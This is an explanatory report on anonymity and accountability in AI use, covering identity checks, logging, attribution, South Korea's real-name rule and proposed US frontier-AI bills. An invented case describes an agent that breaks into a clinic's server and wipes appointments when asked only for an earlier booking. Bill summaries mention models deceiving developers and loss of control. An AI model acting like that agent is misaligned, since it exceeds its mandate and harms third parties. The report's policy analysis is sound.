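# Anonymity and accountability in the use of advanced AI: licensing, identity checks, logging and attribution

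## What anonymity, attribution and accountability mean for AI tools

Anonymity in the use of AI concerns who can identify the person using it, and accountability concerns who can hold that person responsible for that use. Both matter more with AI agents, systems that take actions such as running code or buying goods over many steps, because an agent can harm someone who has never dealt with its user. Governments and companies have proposed licences for models, identity checks on customers, records of use and labels on agents. All of these reduce privacy or free speech to some degree, and most are hard to enforce on models that people run on their own machines.

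### Anonymous to whom

Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010), in *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*, define a person as anonymous to an observer who cannot sufficiently distinguish that person from the others who might have acted. They call everyone who might have acted the "anonymity set". Anonymity is stronger when the set is larger and when its members are more equally likely to have acted. The sender of a request that could have come from any of 50,000 customers has little anonymity if one of them is known for sending requests just like it. Because observers remember what they learn, the set can normally only shrink.

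A pseudonym is an identifier other than a real name, such as an account number. It lets an observer link everything the account did into one history without knowing whose history it is. Pfitzmann and Hansen caution that the word describes a mechanism, not how well it hides anyone. For example, two accounts may look alike from outside even though one customer signed up with a throwaway email address and the other with a passport.

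In anonymous use, nobody can link the activity to a particular person. In pseudonymous use, the activity is tied to a stable label, but some or all parties cannot see whose label it is. In identified use, a given observer knows who the person is.

Much everyday AI use is anonymous to some people but not to others. When a subscriber pays by card, the provider (the company that runs the model and offers access to it) has a billing name, which the state can get with a court order. Someone whom the subscriber harms with the tool cannot see that name, and neither can the public. A rule "against anonymity" could therefore require anything from a name on file with one company to a name on public display, and these requirements differ enormously in how much they reduce privacy. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent or its actions can be linked to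 a legal person (identity binding) without the public ever seeing the link.

### Attribution is not yet accountability

Attribution means establishing which tool, account or person produced an output or an action. The term has a longer history in computer security, where Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016) distinguishes three possible answers to "who did it?": a machine, the person who set the intrusion in motion, and the party ultimately responsible. In Lin's invented scenario, an attack reaches a US Defense Department computer from a machine in Arkansas that belongs to Karen. George, who is in Greece, has taken over her machine. He works for a Russian crime group whose head recently dined with an intelligence officer who complained about the targeted facility. Karen's computer, George and the officer are all defensible answers, and the right one depends on what the investigator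 wants to do. Clark and Landau point out in *Untangling Attribution* (2010) that a defender trying to stop a flood of hostile traffic needs the addresses of the attacking machines immediately. Bringing the attacker to justice requires identifying a person, which is less urgent.

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a professional body. The actor must explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens includes possible consequences in the definition because without them the actor is only supplying information. Openness alone isn't accountability either, because information can be open without anyone in particular scrutinising it. Bovens was writing about European officials, who have names and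 offices, whereas with AI users the first difficulty is identifying the actor.

Attribution can succeed without producing any accountability. Merchants who advertise through spam have to identify themselves to collect payment, so spam can be traced. Clark and Landau observe that distance between jurisdictions or unclear law protects spammers. Lin mentions hacking-for-hire companies that operate openly in countries where the law allows it. A victim abroad may know such a company's name and address but have no court to take it to.

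An account with no known owner can still be penalised, most simply with a ban. *ZK API Usage Credits*, by Crapis and Buterin, proposes a more elaborate penalty as part of a system for paying for a hosted model anonymously. The user locks two sums into a smart contract, a program on a public blockchain that holds money and releases it by fixed rules. The first sum pays for use. In their example, a deposit of 100 digital dollars covers 500 queries, and the provider cannot link the queries to the depositor or to one another. The second sum is a bond for good behaviour, which the provider can destroy if the user asks, for example, for instructions for building a weapon. The provider can never keep the bond, so it does not profit from false accusations, and a public record lets outsiders count how often it punishes users.

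Arithmetic guards the first sum. Every request uses up a numbered ticket and carries one point (*x*, *y*) on a line

*y* = *k* + *a* · *x*

where *k* is the user's secret key, *a* is a number computed from *k* and the ticket number, and *x* is a number computed from the message. One point does not give the line away. If the user spends the same ticket on two different messages, the provider has two points, can solve for *k*, and can use it to claim the deposit. The cheat loses money while the name stays hidden.

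The proposal only partly meets Bovens's definition of accountability. The user faces consequences, but there is no step at which the user explains the request or contests the charge. The proposal also does nothing for anyone the user has harmed, because the bond is destroyed. Pfitzmann and Hansen had described a way to compensate victims, in which funds attached to a pseudonym cover claims against it. In their alternative, an "identity broker" checks the holder's name and undertakes to reveal it in defined circumstances. They write that either arrangement makes accountability possible "in spite of anonymity".

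Bans have a different weakness, which is that a banned user can open a new account. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic analysis of markets in which AI agents trade, argues that reputational losses need not last when a new identity is easy to get. A banned user loses roughly the money and effort it takes to open another account. The threat of losing a deposit is a stronger deterrent, but only up to the deposit's size, and few people would lock up enough money to cover the damage a capable agent can do.

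*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compares four things that people call accountability for AI agents: watching what agents do, giving them public reputations, blocking harmful actions in advance, and keeping a reliable path from a harmful action to a definite legal person. It argues that only the last is enough, because an injured party has no legal remedy against an unknown actor, however closely that actor was watched. Some of the authors work for Chinese state bodies that help run the identity system the paper describes, so they have a stake in this conclusion. It still seems right for large harms, but for small ones, money attached to a pseudonym could compensate the victim without anyone being identified. The paper also concedes that the person identified may be a front who lent their name to somebody else.

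### The chain from chip to victim

Between a user and the person harmed there may stand half a dozen companies, and each sees a different slice.

At the lowest level, the owner of the chips knows who leases its machines but usually knows little about what runs on them. The owner is often also the cloud company, which rents out computing power. A cloud company has its customers' billing details, the network addresses it assigned to them and the amount of computing they used. It can notice a very large deployment from its volume alone, but it may not be able to tell whether agents are behind it. If other firms serve a model to the public, the developer that trained it may know those firms but none of their users. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Microsoft, which built OpenAI's models into its own products.

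The provider, which Chan and colleagues call the deployer, is best placed to keep records because all of the model's inputs and outputs pass through its systems. It can choose not to keep them, and some cloud providers have sold business customers terms under which they store no logs. A reseller buys access in bulk and sells it on, sometimes as a finished agent under its own brand. It deals with the customers directly, while the provider may see a thousand people as one busy account.

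The user knows what the job is for, but may not know whose model is doing it. The agent has the instructions, its intermediate results and any passwords the user handed over, but it can work without the user's name. An outside service that the agent calls, such as a booking site, sees only the requests it receives. The affected party generally knows least, and may not realise that software did the damage unless the agent carries an agent identifier, a label that others can read or look up.

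All this describes a hosted model, which runs on a provider's computers and answers requests sent over the internet. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it on suitable hardware. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that people can use and modify such models without the original developer's oversight. They estimate that open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones and that the gap is narrowing. If a company hosts an open-weight model, it can check customers and keep logs. Users who run the model at home are their own providers, and any logs are on their own disks. If they rent the hardware, the cloud company can still name them as customers.

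### Four things a rule can demand

A law or a company policy can make four kinds of demand on this chain.

1. **Permission to release a model.** Under licensing, a developer may not release a model until an authority has approved it.
2. **Eligibility to use it.** The provider admits only people or organisations with some property, such as being an adult or working in an approved laboratory. Vetted access, in which the provider approves each user beforehand, is the strict form.
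3. **Proof of identity.** A know-your-customer check (KYC), a duty taken from banking, obliges a company to establish who its customer is and to watch for signs of misuse.
4. **Records of use.** A request log shows what an account asked, what the model answered, and when.

Licensing and identity checks are capability restrictions because they limit which models are released and who may use them. Logging and attribution help investigators after an incident, though the prospect of being found may also deter some people.

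These demands are separable, though people often argue for them as a package. A licensed model can have anonymous users. Users can also prove they are eligible without giving a name, since an anonymous credential, a cryptographic proof of some property, can show that its holder is an adult and nothing else. A company that checks identities but keeps no records has a list of customers and can't tell which of them did the harm. With records alone, it can trace the harm to an account but not to a person. He and colleagues describe the same gap as two links that a legal proceeding has to join, one from action to agent and one from agent to person.

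### A break-in at a clinic

Suppose a customer rents an agent for one evening from a small reseller. The reseller runs the agent's software on a server leased from a cloud company, and the software sends each step of the job to a model hosted by a large provider. Around midnight, the agent breaks into a clinic's booking server, copies the patient list and wipes two weeks of appointments. This example is invented, but the chain described above determines how the evidence is divided.

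| Party | Evidence it holds | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | A server log with times, commands and an unfamiliar network address | Whether a person or an agent got in, and on whose behalf |
| Chip owner, if separate | The name of the cloud company leasing the machines | Anything about that night |
| Cloud company | Which customer (the reseller) had that address at midnight | Who was using the reseller's server |
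| Developer, if separate from the provider | Test results showing what the model can do | Who used it |
| Provider | The requests and answers of the attack, under the reseller's account, if it kept them | Which of the reseller's customers was responsible |
| Reseller | The customer's account, email address, payment reference and rental times | Whether those details are genuine |
| Payment company | The cardholder's name | What the money bought in practice |
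| Agent's working files, on the leased server | The customer's instructions and every action taken | Who the customer is, and nothing at all if someone has wiped the server |
| Customer | The purpose of the job | Possibly, how the agent went about it |

No row contains both the act and the name, so investigators would start from the address in the clinic's log, find the cloud company in a public registry, and demand the name of its customer. That customer is the reseller, whose records lead to an account and a payment, and the payment company can identify the cardholder. Lin describes a similar search for an ordinary intrusion and shows where it can fail. An internet company may keep records of its address assignments only briefly, or may have put many subscribers behind one address. If the next company is in another country, investigators may need help from that country's authorities, who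 can refuse. If the clinic's reseller is abroad, takes prepaid vouchers and keeps no customer list, the trail ends there, even though the provider may have a full transcript of the crime.

A cardholder's name does not establish who is responsible either, because the card or the login may be stolen. As Lin remarks, John Doe's car may have killed a pedestrian while someone else was driving. Responsibility also depends on the instructions. A customer who typed "break into this server" is in a very different position from one who asked for an earlier appointment and whose agent broke into the clinic's server to get it. In the second case, the reseller or the developer might also owe the clinic an explanation. Only the provider's log, the agent's working files or the reseller's copy of the instructions could show what the customer asked for.

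The first question the case raises is whether anonymous use can be prevented. A law could have required at least four companies involved with the hosted agent to check a name or keep a record. If the attacker had downloaded an open-weight model and run it at home, the reseller, the provider and the cloud company would not have been involved. The only records would have been the clinic's log and whatever the attacker's internet company had kept.

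Holding users accountable does not always require preventing anonymous use. Demands for real names tend to assume that it does, an assumption that *Anonymity, Identity, and Lies*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, finds "only sometimes true". The clinic could recover some of its losses from a deposit without learning who attacked it. Identity escrow keeps a name sealed until a court or some other set condition opens it. With escrow, the clinic could sue a customer whom neither the reseller nor the provider had been able to name.

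## Whether identifying users prevents or remedies harm

The argument for making AI users identify themselves has four premises:

1. Some uses of AI cause serious harm.
2. Identifiable people hold back, lose their access or pay for the damage more often than unidentified people do.
3. A check at the point of access identifies the right person.
4. The gain outweighs the burden.

All four premises have to hold. If being identified doesn't change what people do, for instance, even a perfect identity check is useless. Premises 3 and 4 depend on how well checks and records work and how much they reduce privacy, which later sections cover.

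### How much harm there is to prevent

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives examples that support the first premise. It describes operations in which people misused the company's model, Claude, and which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment for not leaking it, took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. In another, a group whose methods and targets pointed to Russian state espionage copied more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

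Identifying users could prevent only part of this harm, because some of it would happen without the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but status reports that the user later asked it to edit suggested that the campaign had gone ahead.

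The model seems to matter more in computer break-ins. Anthropic judges that an activist, several criminals and a state spy each attacked many victims in campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This is the company's own estimate, made without a comparison group of attackers working without AI. Still, the first premise seems sound, at least for computer crime.

### Four things a name can do

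The second premise combines four effects. Deterrence works before the act, on people who expect to be found and care about the consequences. Exclusion keeps a known offender from coming back. Investigation uses evidence to find a suspect. Compensation requires a defendant who can pay and whom a court can reach. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls identifying the person in charge a "necessary first step" towards liability, but adds that the law may still hold nobody liable.

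How much of each effect survives depends on the offender.

| Offender | Deterrence | Exclusion | Investigation | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abroad | Weak, unless the home state cooperates | Works until the offender finds another name or provider | May produce a name but no arrest | Rare, unless the offender has assets within a court's reach |
| State-backed | Very weak, since the employer is also the protector | A nuisance to an organisation that can supply new identities | Useful for sanctions and public warnings | Practically none |
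| Careless | Weak against unforeseen harm, though it may encourage supervision | Little use, because there is usually no earlier offence | Strong, because the name is probably genuine | Strong, up to what the person owns or has insured |
| Willing to be caught | None | Useful if there was an earlier warning | Quick but too late | Often little to collect |

The strongest case for identifying users involves careless ones, and it is unusual because almost all the benefit comes after the harm. Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder in 2030 who taps "Yes" when an AI app offers to speed up the home internet. A swarm of agents then uses a defence contractor's network without permission. The householder did not know this was happening, so the prospect of being identified could not have prevented it. But a name gives investigators someone to question and may give the contractor someone to sue.

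Identifying a user can also lead to the wrong target. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes banning a network of accounts that ran romance and investment scams, very likely from Cambodia. Some of the conversations mentioned detention, escape attempts and the criminal liability of people whom traffickers had forced to work as scammers. The person using an account may have been a victim too, and the organisers may not have used the accounts themselves.

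### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea came closest to running a national experiment in identifying users. From July 2007, sites with more than 300,000 daily visitors had to verify people's identities by resident registration number before letting them post. In 2009 the threshold fell to 100,000, which raised the number of sites covered from 37 to 153. The rule did not require sites to show real names beside comments, and most continued to display pseudonyms. It therefore resembled an identity check by an AI provider that keeps users' names on file but does not publish them.

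In *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, Cho and Kim studied two political forums subject to the rule. One displayed pseudonyms and the other had always displayed real names. They counted posts containing any of 34 swear words in the 60 days before and after the rule took effect, and did the same around the same date in 2006, when there was no such rule.

| Share of posts with swear words | 2007, before | 2007, after | 2006, first period | 2006, second period |
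|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum with pseudonyms | 5.16% | 3.71% | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Forum with real names | 4.66% | 4.71% | 6.88% | 5.17% |

On the pseudonym forum, swearing fell by about 1.5 percentage points in 2007, but had risen by 0.7 points over the same weeks of 2006. The difference suggests that the rule cut swearing by about 2.2 points. Cho and Kim conclude that the rule worked there but had no effect on the real-name forum.

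The same subtraction gives an apparent increase of about 1.8 points on the real-name forum, where the rule should have changed nothing. Swearing evidently varies by that much for other reasons, such as the political news of the month, so the fall on the pseudonym forum is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper is also inconsistent about who changed. Its abstract attributes the change to frequent posters, but its analysis of individual users finds that heavy posters were more likely to keep swearing after the rule and one-time posters were less likely to.

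Most large Korean sites were already verifying people when they signed up, and existing subscribers did not have to do anything new. If so, many users were no easier to trace in August 2007 than in June, and any effect on them came from being reminded that the police could find them and from the penalty for online libel, up to three years in prison.

Other assessments were less favourable. A study by the Korea Communications Commission, a government regulator, found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9%, according to a report relayed by Poynter (2012). If that means percentage points, it is close to Cho and Kim's figure. A law article, *Identifying the Problem* (2009), called the system "relatively ineffective" against online libel. Infopackets' *'Real Name Only' Policy Killed in South Korea* attributes the poor results to abusive commenters moving to foreign sites that the law did not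 cover.

The rule may also have driven away some legitimate speech. On Cho and Kim's pseudonym forum, daily posts dropped from 462 to 388 in the first three weeks, though they recovered strongly over six months. *The Implementation and Effects of Real Name Verification Policy on Internet* found a clear short-term fall in comments on Daum, a leading portal, and signs of a longer decline.

South Korea's Constitutional Court ended the real-name rule in August 2012, when all eight judges held that it undermined free speech (Lee, 2012, *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*). The court also found that the rule had done little to curb anonymous libel, according to JURIST's *South Korea high court overturns real name requirement for posting online* (2012). By then, storing users' identities had also created a security risk. Inside Privacy describes a breach in which hackers allegedly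 took the personal details of 35 million South Koreans from one company, and argues that the real-name law made the breach worse.

The Korean evidence is most relevant to casual misuse of AI, such as faking a humiliating picture of a classmate. A teenager who knows that the provider has a name on file may hesitate, much as a commenter might. We can infer little from it about planned crime, where the offender stands to gain money or is doing a job. A person libelled in a public comment can also see it and complain, whereas nobody outside the provider sees a user's request to a chatbot, so the chance of being caught depends on what the provider notices. Just as Korean commenters could escape identification by moving to foreign sites, AI users can do so by switching to open-weight models.

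### SIM cards and bank accounts

Many governments require people to show identification when they buy a SIM card, so that phone calls used in extortion and kidnapping can be traced. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, wrote in *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016) that there was no empirical evidence that registration directly reduces crime. Operators have a reason to be sceptical because they pay for the checks, and the evidence is lacking partly because there haven't been good studies.

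Mexico introduced SIM card registration in 2009 and repealed it three years later. Its Senate noted that daily extortion calls had risen by 40% between 2009 and 2010 and kidnappings by 8%. Those figures cannot show that registration failed, because violent crime was already rising and might have risen faster without it. The Senate's more persuasive reason was that the policy had assumed criminals would use SIM cards registered in their own names.

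An AI account is about as easy to lend, sell or steal as a SIM card. In one of Anthropic's cases, the ShinyHunters affiliates took a company's API key, a secret code that lets software use a model on the owner's account, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An identity check on that account would have identified the company whose key was stolen. AI providers have an advantage over phone companies because they can examine what customers do with the service, while phone companies don't normally listen to calls.

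Banks have spent heavily on checking customers for decades, but authorities recover little criminal money. *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows* (United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, 2011) estimated that authorities worldwide seize or freeze less than 1% of laundered criminal money, and probably around 0.2%. *Does crime still pay?* (Europol, 2016) estimated that authorities in the European Union froze or seized 2.2% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and finally confiscated 1.1%. *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (Pol, 2020) calculated that banks and other businesses spend more than a hundred times as much on compliance as authorities recover.

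These percentages are rough because nobody knows how much criminal money there is. They also measure only recovery. Bank checks may also discourage some laundering or help convict people whose money has already gone, but there is no comparable banking system without checks to test this against. The figures do show that knowing customers' names will not by itself return much money to victims.

Compensation is likely to be even harder with AI, because a bank can freeze the money in a criminal's account, whereas an AI provider has only a transcript and perhaps some unspent credit.

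### Finding misusers by their behaviour

AI providers already catch misusers, mostly by looking at what accounts do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious computer activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found them. The paper scored each account's risk based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain some of the rise.

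The best single marker of a dangerous user was a request for help moving between machines in a network the user had already entered. Technical skill was a poor marker, and a passport check would have revealed neither. But the sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught and had enough detail about, so it cannot be used to estimate how many others escaped notice.

Behaviour is a less reliable guide to who someone is. Anthropic says that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it, because AI lets amateurs work like professionals. Investigators look for other clues. OpenAI traced one set of accounts to mainland China partly because they were busiest during Chinese office hours. Their users claimed to work for a Hong Kong company but wrote in the simplified characters used on the mainland. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026)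 describes operators who asked ChatGPT, in Russian, to remove any linguistic clues that they were Russian.

In October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about one Russian and one Iranian campaign. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that both groups hid their locations with VPNs, which route internet traffic through another country. The Russian group controlled a sham research centre in Latin America through an invented person. Local employees did the centre's research, apparently without knowing whom they worked for. The Iranian group pitched articles to editors under the names of seven fake journalists and got nearly 100 published or republished.

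These disguises fooled editors and employees but not OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russians used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior, which made those reports visible to OpenAI.

OpenAI named no individual in either the Russian or the Iranian campaign. It found signs of a link between the Russian group and an organisation known as Politology but made no firm attribution, and it did not say who was behind the Iranian campaign. It banned the accounts and passed information to the authorities. Detection was also slow, as the earliest known Iranian article dates from July 2025, fifteen months before the announcement.

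Identity checks would have made the operators' work harder but might not have stopped them. A group that can invent a research director and hire unwitting staff could ask one of those employees to open an account under their real name, and investigators would then find that employee first.

Bans do not keep such groups away permanently. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) lists an Iranian operation, STORM-2035, under "recidivist" activity. The October 2025 edition reports that the group behind a campaign OpenAI had disrupted the year before was later linked to another that used Anthropic's model. A name held only by OpenAI would not have kept the group off Anthropic's model.

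The strongest evidence for identifying users comes from a different kind of offender. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI's misuse-detection systems had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and that the company had banned it without telling the police. About a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities. According to Fortune (2026), they decided against it, and the company believed her activity did not meet its criteria for an imminent threat.

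paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reported that OpenAI discovered the shooter's second account only after the police announced her name. A verified name on both accounts might have exposed the second one months earlier. It is unknown whether losing it would have changed anything, since she could have gone to another provider or done without. Her victims' families complain most about OpenAI's choice not to call the police when it had seen enough to ban her, rather than about a failure to identify her.

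The threat of punishment could not deter someone prepared to die, and the police did not need OpenAI's help to identify her. Any compensation will have to come from OpenAI. Families filed seven lawsuits against the company in April 2026, and The New York Times (2026) reported that survivors filed 30 more in September.

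## Licences, registration and powers to block a model

The Tumbler Ridge families are suing the company that ran the model, and most laws and bills on the most advanced models likewise place duties only on the developer, not the user. Such rules can keep a dangerous capability off the market without anyone having to identify its potential users. They can also lead indirectly to identity checks, because a regulator that sets conditions for a release can require the developer to check users' identities.

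### Five instruments

Under a disclosure duty, a developer must publish how it manages risks and report accidents. Under registration, it must file its details with an authority, which does not judge the model. Under mandatory testing, a government or private tester examines the model. A power to halt lets an official order a developer to withdraw a model from the market or stop work on it. Under licensing, a developer cannot release a model until an authority has approved the release.

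Licensing had early support in the US Senate. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for risky uses such as facial recognition, would have had to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would have had to manage risks, test models before release and report incidents. Congress did not adopt the framework, and in 2025 the two senators instead proposed a bill requiring testing by the Department of Energy. Under that bill, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a developer that did not comply could not release a covered model, even as open source.

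The penalties below come from the 2025 testing bill, California's law of the same year, and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July.

| Instrument | Who must act | Trigger | If the regulator does nothing | Example of a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developer | Training or releasing a large model, or an accident | The model stays on sale | Up to $1 million per violation (California) |
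| Registration | Developer | Passing a size threshold | The developer can operate once it has filed | $10,000 a day (FRONTIER) |
| Mandatory testing | Developer and tester | A planned release | The model waits only if the law makes a finished test a condition of release | At least $1 million a day (2025 bill) |
| Power to halt | Regulator | Evidence of serious danger | The model stays on sale | Up to $10 million per violation per day (FRONTIER) |
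| Licensing | Developer, then regulator | A planned release | The model stays off the market | Fines or loss of the licence |

The fourth column matters most when the regulator is short of staff. Suppose companies want to release thirty models in a year and the regulator can examine only ten. The other twenty go on sale unexamined if the regulator has only a power to halt releases, but they stay off the market under licensing, even if they are harmless. A legislature can limit this delay by treating an application as approved when the regulator misses a deadline, but the twenty models then go on sale unexamined once the deadline passes.

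### The FRONTIER Act

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills that were before Congress or in draft in early December 2026 and have not become law. All three would create a new regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The oldest is the FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It developed from the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft the two released in June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes that draft. Trahan has since revised the bill, but Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The July text sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

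| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; pay for a yearly outside audit; register |
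| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion in that period | Hire a licensed private verifier |

A private company that registers has to name everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or held one in the previous five years, while a public company has to name only an owner of at least half. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this the first federal registry of frontier developers and welcomes that the Commerce Department would know who owns them. The penalty for not registering is weak. At $10,000 a day, it comes to $3.65 million a year, about 1% of the smallest covered company's average annual spending on AI development. Breaking the reporting rules could cost up to $1 million a day.

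The bill would license only verifiers. A licensed verifier would see the developer's unredacted records and report to the government and the developer at least every six months. It would judge whether, given the developer's precautions, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A bad report would not stop a release, but a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model.

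An emergency order starts as a provisional order, which the Secretary can issue on a preliminary judgement, and without a hearing if the danger is too urgent. It lapses after 45 days at most. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary must make a fresh finding to renew it. A model can therefore be released unless the Secretary acts, both before an order and when one expires. The developer can demand a quick hearing inside the department, but apart from constitutional challenges it cannot go to court until there is a final order, so it could lose the use of a model for six weeks before a judge looked at the facts.

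The order would cover modified copies of the model and bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly acting with them. That list does not include a stranger who had already downloaded the weights and was working alone.

One clause would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The president could no longer put informal pressure on a company instead, and a company that came under such pressure could sue.

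### MONITOR and SAFE

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent verification organisations for testing. They think it would in effect write into law what the Trump administration already does. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had already called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and argued for making them compulsory.

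The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release. Developers would not formally need a licence, but the on-site testing and mandatory standards may make the bill little different from MONITOR in practice.

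SAFE also goes beyond individual models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could limit how fast the capabilities of a company's models grow or what goes into developing them, and could require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

The most useful part of SAFE for someone harmed by an agent is its liability rule, which would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Suppose the customer whose agent broke into the clinic's booking server had asked only for an earlier appointment. The clinic could sue the developer without finding the customer. It would still need to trace the break-in to a model, but that is easier than tracing it to a person.

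Congress has plenty of other proposals before it:

- Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports.
- The AI Kill Switch Act, which Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced, would make developers keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut off their most powerful systems. According to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, the government could order them to use it.
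- A Senate draft described by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, combined a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block models with an override of state AI laws.

A shutdown switch only works on systems that the developer still controls, so it adds little where people run copies of a model themselves.

### Whether any of them checks users

The July FRONTIER text doesn't require anyone to check users. Developers must publish any general restrictions on using a model, but they choose those restrictions themselves. Large developers must name their bigger owners and official contacts, and auditors must list their staff, but no one has to name a customer. Hashim and colleagues mention no user checks in MONITOR or SAFE. The announcement of SAFE's outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office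 of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), lists safety frameworks, incident reporting and transparency, and doesn't mention user checks either.

Officials could still bring in user checks under any of the three. A regulator that approves releases might approve one on condition that only vetted customers get access, and a government safety standard might contain the same condition. FRONTIER's emergency orders come closest to an explicit requirement. They can restrict use by "particular persons or categories of persons", and a provider could hardly exclude a category of people without finding out who its users are. The July text would also leave states free to regulate users and to require age checks.

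The government would also learn little about ordinary misuse from FRONTIER's incident reports. These cover four kinds of critical safety incident: theft of a model's weights or tampering with them, catastrophic harm, loss of control of the model, and the model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Catastrophic harm means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. If the customer had ordered the attack on the clinic, the developer would have nothing to report. It would also have nothing to report if there were a thousand separate thefts of $2 million each, although the losses would total $2 billion.

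The bill sets a 24-hour deadline for telling the police about an incident that puts lives at immediate risk, but only if it is a critical safety incident. On this wording, OpenAI would have had no duty to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025, because one user's alarming conversations don't fit any of the four kinds of critical safety incident.

### The rules already in force or agreed

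California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of the three laws requires approval before a model is released. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it threatens life. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but shortens the usual reporting deadline to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits, which IAPP's *A view from DC* calls its main distinguishing feature.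 The California and New York laws do not require developers to check who their users are.

These laws are still new. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that the choices California makes in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

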